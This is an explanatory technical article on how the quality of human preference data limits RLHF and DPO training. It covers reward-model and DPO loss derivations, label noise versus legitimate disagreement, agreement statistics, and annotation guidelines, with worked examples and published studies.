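# Why the quality of preference data limits RLHF and DPO

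## What is preference data, and how do RLHF and DPO use it?

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. At that stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions, and its training does not indicate which of two correct answers is clearer or safer. Developers add that information in post-training, partly through preference data. These are records in which a person, or sometimes another model, compared two answers to the same request and marked one as better.

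Developers use these records in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate model to predict the comparisons, then train the language model to write answers that the separate model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate model.

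In his open textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), Nathan Lambert places preference training between two other kinds of post-training in use in 2026. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the format of an answer from examples. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks where a program can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution. Preference training is used where no such check exists, such as when one explanation is clearer than another. Lambert also writes that dealing with subtle biases in the data makes the difference between good and great RLHF training. RLHF and DPO start from the same preference records, so his claim would apply to both. Whether it holds depends on what a record contains and what each method computes from it.

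### From a prompt to a recorded preference

Suppose a language model generates two responses to the prompt "At what temperature does water boil at the top of Mount Everest?" Response A is "About 70 °C, because the air pressure is much lower there." Response B is "Water boils at 100 °C. This is a fixed physical property of water, so altitude makes no difference, although the cold air may mean that the water takes longer to heat." A person, called an annotator, reads the prompt and both responses and picks A. The prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ form a preference pair ($w$ and $l$ stand for "win" and "lose").

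Annotators usually record more than this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later RLHF. About 40 hired contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so one careless ranking can put many wrong pairs into the data. The contractors also scored responses from 1 to 7 for quality and ticked yes-or-no flags, for example for invented facts or harmful advice.

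Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that ran from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, with no option for a tie. Other interfaces offer five points, including a tie. As Lambert notes, developers generally reduce these ratings to a binary label before training a reward model. The label is then the same whether the annotator found one response obviously better or hesitated before choosing it.

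The "chosen" response in a pair is the one labelled better than the alternative. Both may be wrong, and the pair can still be useful if the label picks out the less wrong one. Because models differ in their writing habits, developers prefer on-policy data, meaning pairs whose responses come from the current version of the model in training or, in practice, often from a close relative of it. Outsiders know these formats better than they know how the large laboratories run their labelling. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had appeared with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

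### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward model

A comparison is not yet something a training algorithm can maximise. The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score $r$, the formula for two responses to a prompt becomes

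$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

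Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two responses' scores differ by 1, annotators will prefer the lower-scoring one 27% of the time. The model predicts very few such labels when the gap is wide, so it doesn't account for an annotator who presses the wrong key one time in ten, even on easy pairs. It also gives each response a single score, so no set of scores fits if annotators on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert lists several ways human preferences break the assumptions of utility theory: they can form such cycles, they shift over time, and they depend on how the question is framed. His textbook nonetheless calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

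To obtain the scores, developers build a reward model. They take a language model, usually one that has already gone through instruction fine-tuning, and give it a final layer that returns a single number for a prompt and response. They then adjust its parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

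The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all pairs, and the difference inside the brackets is the margin. Suppose the reward model scores the Everest responses at 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The margin is 1 and the loss is 0.31. The formula has no term for doubt about the label. If the annotator had picked B by mistake, the same scores would give a margin of −1 and a loss of 1.31, and training would raise B's score and lower A's.

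### The RLHF objective

The reward model now stands in for the annotators. The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi_\theta$, should produce responses with high scores, and it should do so without straying far from a fixed copy of itself, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

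The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses the policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the policy could otherwise collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

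Developers usually optimise this objective with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response and the reward model scores it. The algorithm subtracts the penalty from the score, then makes responses that did well more probable. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts with human rankings to train the reward model and 31,000 prompts with no human labels for this last step. The Everest pair affects this step only through the scores that the reward model gives to other responses, which no annotator has read. A wrong label can therefore do damage wherever the reward model generalises from it.

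### How DPO turns the objective into a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. First, write the KL penalty as an average, so that the policy maximises the expected value of $r(x,y)-\beta\log\rho(x,y)$, where $\rho(x,y)$ is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into the minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{g(x,y)}\right],\qquad\text{where } g(x,y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

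If the denominator were a probability distribution, this would be a KL divergence, which is smallest when the two distributions coincide. The denominator does not sum to 1, but dividing it by its total, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that, and $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward:

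$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The second step is to take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\rho^*$ is the ratio $\rho$ for the best policy $\pi^*$.

Third, put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. That formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so the term nobody can compute drops out. What remains is a probability of preference in terms of the two language models alone. The last step replaces the ideal policy $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and fits it to the recorded preferences, exactly as one would fit a reward model:

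$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad\text{where } \rho_\theta(x,y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Each term $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is an implicit reward, a score computed from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to a response. Substituting this implicit reward into the reward model loss gives the DPO loss. DPO has no separate KL penalty; the constraint enters through the reference model in the ratios, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability, the implicit reward can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Such a term changes neither the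 preferences nor the best policy.

The equivalence holds for the ideal solution. With a finite set of preference pairs, the two methods differ in at least one way, since RLHF samples and scores new responses during training, while DPO uses only the responses already in the data.

### The Everest pair in numbers

A language model builds a response from tokens (words or pieces of words), and the log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Longer responses therefore tend to have lower log-probabilities. Suppose that partway through DPO training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the two models assign the following log-probabilities to the Everest responses.

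| Response | Reference model | Policy | Log ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, chosen (70 °C) | −20 | −18 | +2 | +0.2 |
| B, rejected (100 °C) | −35 | −38 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. The logistic function turns this into a 62% probability that A is preferred, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so both log ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69 whichever response was labeled "chosen". If the annotator had marked B by mistake, the loss would now be 0.97 and the update would be stronger, because DPO gives more weight to pairs whose labels contradict its implicit reward.

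The value of $\beta$ determines how far the policy has to move from the reference model. For A to have a 90% chance of winning, the margin must reach 2.2. At $\beta=0.1$, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, the log ratios must differ by 22, so the policy's odds of A against B must be about 3.5 billion times the reference model's. At $\beta=0.5$, which they used for summarisation, a factor of 81 is enough.

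The loss also depends only on the gap between A and B. If the policy's log-probabilities were −21 for A and −41 for B, the margin would again be 0.5, even though the correct answer would be less likely than before training. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert warns of this drift and gives the example of a DPO run of Olmo, a small open model, in which the margin widens while the chosen response's probability can still fall.

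### Label noise, label bias and legitimate disagreement

A label can differ from the one the developer wanted because the annotator made a mistake. After three hours of work, someone who knows that water boils at about 70 °C on Everest might click on the wrong answer. On another pair, the same kind of mistake might favour the shorter answer or the politer one. Wrong labels like these, which don't consistently favour one kind of answer, are called label noise. With enough pairs they partly cancel out, but they still weaken the signal.

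Now suppose many annotators do not check the physics and pick B because it is longer and looks more thorough. This is label bias, which is error that consistently favours some feature, here length, over the quality the annotators were meant to judge. Collecting more labels from the same people does not help, because it gives the reward model, or the policy, stronger evidence that annotators prefer longer answers.

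People can disagree about which answer is better without anyone making a mistake. If B were instead a correct answer with two extra sentences on air pressure, a climber who wants to cook pasta might prefer the shorter answer and a physics student the longer one. The right label can also depend on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when they collected training labels, but truthfulness and harmlessness in their final evaluations. When a user requests something harmful, opposite labels could therefore each be right under the instructions given at the time.

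The literature can blur these distinctions. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) defines a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as the judgement of domain experts. This definition covers both biased labels and random mistakes, and it assumes that each pair has a right answer.

### Measuring agreement

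The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the percentage of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. Among the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data it was 72.6%. Two people who toss coins would agree on half of all pairs, so the figure looks better than it is. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

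where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement one would expect by chance. With two labels in equal use, $p_e$ is 0.5, and 73% agreement gives (0.73 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.46, a little under half of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. The correction matters more for rare labels. If two annotators each flag 2% of responses as violent, chance alone produces 96% agreement, and an observed 97% amounts to a kappa of only about 0.23.

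Neither measure gives the share of labels that are correct. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and each annotator finds it 84% of the time, independently of the others. Two annotators will then agree on 73% of pairs, and a perfect reward model would match any one annotator's labels 84% of the time. Suppose instead that 46% of the pairs are obvious to everyone and each annotator picks at random on the rest. Agreement is again 73%, but now no reward model can do better than 73%. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the preferences of annotators in their training set with 72.4% accuracy. That is close to the maximum in the second case and well below it in the first, and we can't tell from the agreement rate alone which case is closer to the truth. A shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, also raises agreement.

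### What it would take to call data quality the binding constraint

The term "binding constraint" comes from mathematical optimisation. In preference training, it means the factor whose improvement would raise the result most while the others stay fixed. Candidates include the algorithm, the preference data, and the model that enters post-training. That starting model is a serious candidate because the opening chapter of the RLHF Book attributes the vast majority of a finished model's potential to it.

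Evidence that data quality limits performance has to come from experiments that change one factor at a time. Gao and colleagues used DPO throughout and corrupted a growing share of the labels. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model beat its own starting point. Above a noise rate of 40%, another ten percentage points of wrong labels could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Below 30%, the same increase lowered it by less than ten points. Rafailov and colleagues instead compared two algorithms on the same summarisation preferences. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%.

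The four points for the algorithm and the 20 or 30 for the data can't be compared directly, because the two groups trained different models against different baselines. Nor has anyone shown that swapping PPO for DPO is as big a change as correcting a tenth of the labels. A proper test would try better and worse labels with each algorithm in the same setting, using improvements that a developer could realistically make. The claim would hold if cleaner labels improved the result more than a better algorithm did, across several base models and at the error rates of real datasets. An algorithm that recovered most of the loss from bad labels without correcting them would be evidence against it.

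The evaluation also has to be independent of the preference labels being tested. If annotators who favour long answers both label the training data and judge the finished model, they will count longer answers as progress. AI judges can have the same bias. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare summaries and found that, with a simple prompt, it preferred longer and more repetitive ones than people did. Its win rates came closer to human judgement after they added a request for concision to the prompt.

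## How much do annotators disagree, and how much of that is error?

Better labels can improve a model only to the extent that the existing ones are wrong. Nobody can count the wrong ones directly, because most prompts have no answer key. Researchers instead infer an error rate from how often annotators disagree, and that inference depends on why they disagree.

### Agreement in older and newer datasets

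The early figures come from OpenAI. In Stiennon et al. (2020), researchers who compared the same summaries agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two years later, InstructGPT's training annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and labelled no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, so careful selection does not necessarily raise agreement.

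More recently, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets for *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and an annotator's preference is the difference between their scores for the two responses. Zhang and colleagues called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

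| Data | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers | 73% of pairs |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Training annotators | 72.6% of pairs |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Annotators outside the training group | 77.3% of pairs |
| MultiPref | Four per pair | Weighted kappa 0.268; 39% of pairs diverge |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five per pair | Weighted kappa 0.389; 24% of pairs diverge |

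Weighted kappa corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa, but it weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. If two annotators prefer the same response, one slightly and the other strongly, their disagreement lowers kappa much less than if they strongly preferred opposite responses. The values in the table are therefore not comparable with the kappa of 0.46 that corresponds to 73% agreement on two labels.

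MultiPref's annotators did not necessarily disagree more than InstructGPT's. MultiPref's 39% divergence is among four people, who have more opportunities to disagree than the two who differed on 27% of InstructGPT's pairs. If any two of the four agree 73% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will agree on only about half of the pairs.

Annotators can also disagree more than the published data shows. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to put them back to study them.

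### From agreement to an error rate

If every pair has a correct label, all pairs are equally hard and each annotator errs independently with probability $e$, the agreement rate $A$ fixes the error rate:

$$A=(1-e)^2+e^2,\qquad e=\frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

For $A=0.73$ this gives $e\approx0.16$. If three such annotators vote, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err, which has probability $3e^2(1-e)+e^3\approx0.07$. With five annotators, the probability of a wrong majority falls to about 0.03.

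Taking the majority of three labels per pair would cut errors by more than half if all pairs were equally difficult, but it would not help if the 73% agreement came from a mixture of obvious pairs (46%) and pure guesses (54%). In that case, 27% of individual labels would be wrong, and the majority label would be wrong just as often because the majority of three guesses is no more accurate than one guess.

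A dataset with four votes per pair can show whether the pairs are closer to being equally hard or to being a mixture of obvious pairs and guesses. If they were equally hard, about 50% of pairs would get a unanimous vote, 39% would split three to one and 11% would split two to two. With the mixture, the shares would be 53%, 27% and 20%. Developers therefore learn more from the full distribution of votes than from the average. However, both calculations assume that annotators make errors independently, and voting cannot remove a mistake that most of them share.

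Wrong labels distort the evaluation of reward models too. Suppose 25% of the test labels are flipped, without regard to where the model errs, and the model picks the truly better response 90% of the time. It matches the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25=0.70.$$

If a random 25% of the test labels were wrong, a perfect model would score only 75%. Raising a model's true accuracy from 90% to 95% would add 2.5 points to its measured score, a gain that could easily go undetected on a small test set.

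### How researchers obtained the published noise rates

Gao and colleagues introduced their experiments by stating that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are noisy, and compiled a table of rates from earlier work. Only one row covers human labels, giving 19% to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots. The other rows give rates of 15% to about 41% for reward models and language models acting as judges. Those rates are typically measured against human labels, so an annotator's mistake counts as the model's error.

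Any measured noise rate also includes the errors of whoever provides the reference labels. If a crowd worker mislabels 16% of pairs and an expert independently mislabels 10%, they will disagree on about 23% of pairs. A researcher who treats the expert as infallible would overestimate the worker's error rate by about seven percentage points.

Software has produced higher estimates of label error in human data. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors. Cleanlab flags examples where a classifier that wasn't trained on them confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and 48% of SHP, another human-labelled dataset. It flagged between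 1% and 6% of HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF.

This kind of estimate can be circular, because the classifier is trained on the same labels it is used to check. If most annotators favour long answers, the classifier will learn to predict that long answers win. Cleanlab will then accept the biased labels and flag the label of an annotator who correctly chose a short answer. It can also flag correct labels on examples that are hard for the classifier to predict.

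The format of the data probably explains part of the 39% as well. Pan and colleagues model single responses, and the three datasets with low rates have a score for each response, but HH-RLHF records only which of two responses won. Its 321,600 samples are about twice the roughly 161,000 pairs in its training set, which suggests that the analysis treated each response as a separate item, labeled good if chosen and bad if rejected. On the Everest question, the answer "Water boils at about 80 °C up there" should win against "100 °C" and lose against "70 °C". A classifier that receives the answer alone cannot reliably predict its label, so Cleanlab may flag a comparison that the annotator got right.

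*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses several labels per pair. Its method assumes that each pair has a true preference that can't be observed directly, and estimates how likely each annotator is to give each label for each possible true preference. It alternates between inferring the true preferences from these probabilities and updating the probabilities from the inferred preferences. Annotators who usually match the inferred preferences get high reliability scores and more influence on the next inference.

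This is circular in a different way, because an annotator who is right when most colleagues are wrong will appear unreliable. Huang and colleagues write that the hidden preference is a statistical estimate and need not be the one objectively correct answer. But in training they give pairs with a split vote less weight than unanimous ones, though always at least half the maximum. That makes sense if dissent is mostly error, but if it reflects different needs, the method gives less weight to the pairs on which users differ.

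### When annotators judge the same pair twice

Repeating a question to the same person avoids some of these problems, because differences in taste between people cannot explain a changed answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. The paper's 87 participants compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. A model wrote both answers, one with access to personal facts about the participant and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden.

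When participants judged 75 comparisons a second time, they preferred the same response in 51, a test-retest consistency of 68%. They repeated 34 of the 46 choices (74%) they had first marked "much better" and 17 of the 29 (59%) they had marked "slightly better". A change to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, so not every inconsistent answer was a reversal.

If we apply the formula above to two judgements by one person, 68% consistency corresponds to an error rate of 20% per judgement. But the sample is small, so sampling error alone puts the true consistency between roughly 57% and 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. The researchers had chosen pairs whose responses differed substantially, so the test was not dominated by near-identical answers.

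If slight preferences really are less stable, developers who reduce ratings to binary labels lose an easy way to identify the doubtful labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* accounts for this possible instability by testing its reward model only on "much better" judgements.

### Labels that may not express a preference

An unstable label need not be a careless one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF research skips the question of whether annotators have a preference at all. They draw on survey research, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

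- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real view and responds because the task requires it. They recommend excluding such answers or giving them less weight.
- A constructed preference is a judgement that someone assembles on the spot from whatever features stand out. It carries some information but may change with the wording.
- A measurement artifact arises from the procedure, for example when an annotator misreads the task or rates a response without reading it.
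- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, and developers can use it for training even when annotators differ.

A search of PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses, found 44 cases where the same annotator rated an identical response to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

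Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These shares don't apply to annotation in general because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic content as non-attitudes. We can't tell from the scores whether the annotator had no view, misused the slider or was annoyed with the chatbot.

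PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were, also tested sensitivity to wording. On three pairs of prompts considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On four other pairs, where one prompt should have been rated as more harmful, 7.9% of the paired ratings were clearly higher for the other prompt. These percentages are rough because there were only seven pairs and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

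Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, rather than across repeated ratings of the same prompt. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected for random groups of prompts that the same person had rated. Someone who sees large differences between two privacy prompts will therefore score as inconsistent, even if those differences are real.

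They then simulated votes by five annotators at a time and counted a prompt as harmful when a majority rated it above 50 on the 100-point scale. Compared with votes drawn from all annotators, 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. The appendix does not show how these counts produce 18.6%. The simulation also lacks a control using a random half of the annotators, which would probably change some labels too.

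The direction of the difference is more informative than the number of flips. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half would make the labels stricter as well as more consistent. Nobody has shown that the stricter labels are more correct, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Both datasets also contain ratings of single items, so a 15-point change in a rating would not necessarily reverse a comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task.

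### Disagreement as information

Zhang and colleagues reach a very different conclusion about why annotators disagree. They studied samples of pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators' preferences diverged, and listed the likely causes. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 more such pairs from each dataset with these causes, allowing more than one per pair.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
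|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error, and that over 75% involve factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Disputes about refusals made up most of the rest. Annotators in MultiPref often disagreed about which of two refusals was better, while HelpSteer2 had no such cases.

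If the coding is accurate, factual errors and other defects in the responses contribute to the disagreement in 14% of MultiPref's diverging pairs. Diverging pairs make up 39% of the dataset, so this is about 5% of all pairs. The same calculation gives about 6% for HelpSteer2. In these cases, one annotator may have missed a mistake, or both may have noticed it and weighed it differently.

Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses without asking the annotators, so their coding cannot establish how many of the remaining disagreements were genuine. Two model-written answers nearly always differ in length or format, so even if an annotator clicked at random, a researcher looking for a reason could attribute the disagreement to verbosity. Coding pairs on which annotators agreed would show how often these differences appear without a disagreement. The three coders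 agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

There is better evidence that standard training loses information about disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset. The models separated the two responses about as decisively on diverging pairs as on pairs with high agreement, even when trained on every individual vote. The researchers then trained models that predict a range of rewards for each response, which improved the AUROC for recognising diverging pairs by 0.16. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random diverging pair above a random agreed one (0.5 is chance).

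### What a reward model learns from pooled preferences

When people with different views label the same data, a single score for each response has to combine those views. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how the Bradley–Terry loss combines them. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions for a particular batch, or a momentary lapse of attention.

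Their theorem says that the learned scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that rewards a candidate for every rival it beats. For a response $a$ among a set of alternatives $\mathcal{A}$, the count is

$$\text{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b),$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly selected pairs and a model flexible enough to give every response any score.

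The reason is visible in the condition for minimising the loss. Leaving out a small regularisation term, the best scores $\hat u$ satisfy

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)\qquad\text{for every } a.$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ against all the other responses, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual wins.

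Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 70%, while C's is 20%. A reward model trained on these comparisons will therefore give B the highest score, although most annotators prefer A.

The 60% could change this by falsely claiming to rank the responses A, C, B. B's average would then fall to 40%, and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences.

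Pooling also ignores how much an outcome matters to each person. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most users are from high-income families who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users mildly dislike the information and lose 1 unit each, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. The average user gains 3.2 units from the information, but the option without it wins 80% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on those comparisons will score that option higher.

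Hidden context includes random mistakes, so none of this shows that disagreement in real datasets is legitimate. If all annotators share the same ranking and flip 25% of labels at random, the Borda count recovers that ranking. The Borda count produces surprising results only when groups of labels differ systematically.

Some of the disagreement in HH-RLHF comes from the instructions Anthropic gave annotators. It asked them to prefer helpful and honest responses in one part of the data, and responses that did not comply with harmful requests in another. Siththaranjan and colleagues combined the two parts and trained a model to predict a distribution of scores. The model's predictions were more uncertain where the two goals conflicted.

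### Evidence that would separate error from difference

To separate real differences in preference from error, several people need to label the same pairs, and each of them needs to label some pairs twice. If one annotator prefers the short answer on both Monday and Thursday, while a colleague prefers the long answer both times, they have different views. If both change their minds on Thursday, Monday's disagreement is weak evidence of what either of them prefers.

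Comparing how often annotators repeat their own labels with how often they agree with one another can show whether they hold different views. If both rates are 80%, there is no sign that they do. If annotators repeat their own labels 80% of the time but agree with one another only 60% of the time, some of their disagreement must come from stable differences between them. The available figures don't allow this comparison, because the analysis of MultiPref compares different people, and in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* each participant judged pairs that drew on their own history.

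Preferences should also carry over from one pair to another. An annotator who likes brevity will choose shorter answers on many prompts, so a researcher could predict some of their dissenting votes from their other choices. Random mistakes can't be predicted this way. When a prompt has a checkable answer, as the Everest question does, an expert can determine which votes were mistakes.

An annotator can give the same label every time and still be wrong. One who always picks the longer answer will make the same choices when shown the same pairs again. So will one who consistently understands "helpful" differently from the developer. Repeating the labeling cannot fix that misunderstanding, because it comes from unclear criteria.

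Repeating items is still a cheap first step. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-item task would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with 20 or more other items between an item and its repeat so that annotators are less likely to remember their earlier answers.

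## How do annotation guidelines decide what a label means?

A preference label records which response an annotator chose, but not the standard they used. That standard comes from the annotation guidelines, the written instructions on which qualities count and which take priority when they conflict. Where the guidelines leave a question open, each annotator has to decide alone, and two careful annotators can decide differently.

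### What guidelines have to settle

Some guidelines leave almost everything to the annotator's judgment. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a low-cost simulator of human feedback, also collected human labels, and it instructed annotators to choose "based on your own preference". Other guidelines are much more detailed. Ouyang and colleagues published part of their instructions for InstructGPT, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta set up labelling for its chat models of the same name. The two projects made different choices on nearly every point.

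| Decision | Ouyang and colleagues | *Llama 2* |
|---|---|---|
| Which qualities count? | Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness | Helpfulness and safety, each with its own guidelines |
| Which wins in a conflict? | Helpfulness in training labels; truthfulness and harmlessness in final evaluations | No single ranking; Meta trained a separate reward model for each |
| May annotators record a tie? | Yes | No, but they can mark a choice as "negligibly better" or unsure |
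| Do they record strength of preference? | They score each response from 1 to 7 | Yes, on four levels |
| What if both responses are bad? | In final evaluations, the one less likely to harm the user wins; if that is unclear, a tie | Annotators still choose one and record that both are unsafe |

These choices change how training uses the same judgement, for example when an annotator finds one response only slightly better. About 18% of the labels in *AlpacaFarm* recorded such a slight preference, partly because some responses differed only in punctuation, and its experiments gave these labels the same weight as any other. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, then dropped the ties before training the reward model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for a later model, Meta kept only the pairs in the top two of four levels of preference strength.

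For Llama 2, Meta built the strength of preference into the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)-m\big),$$

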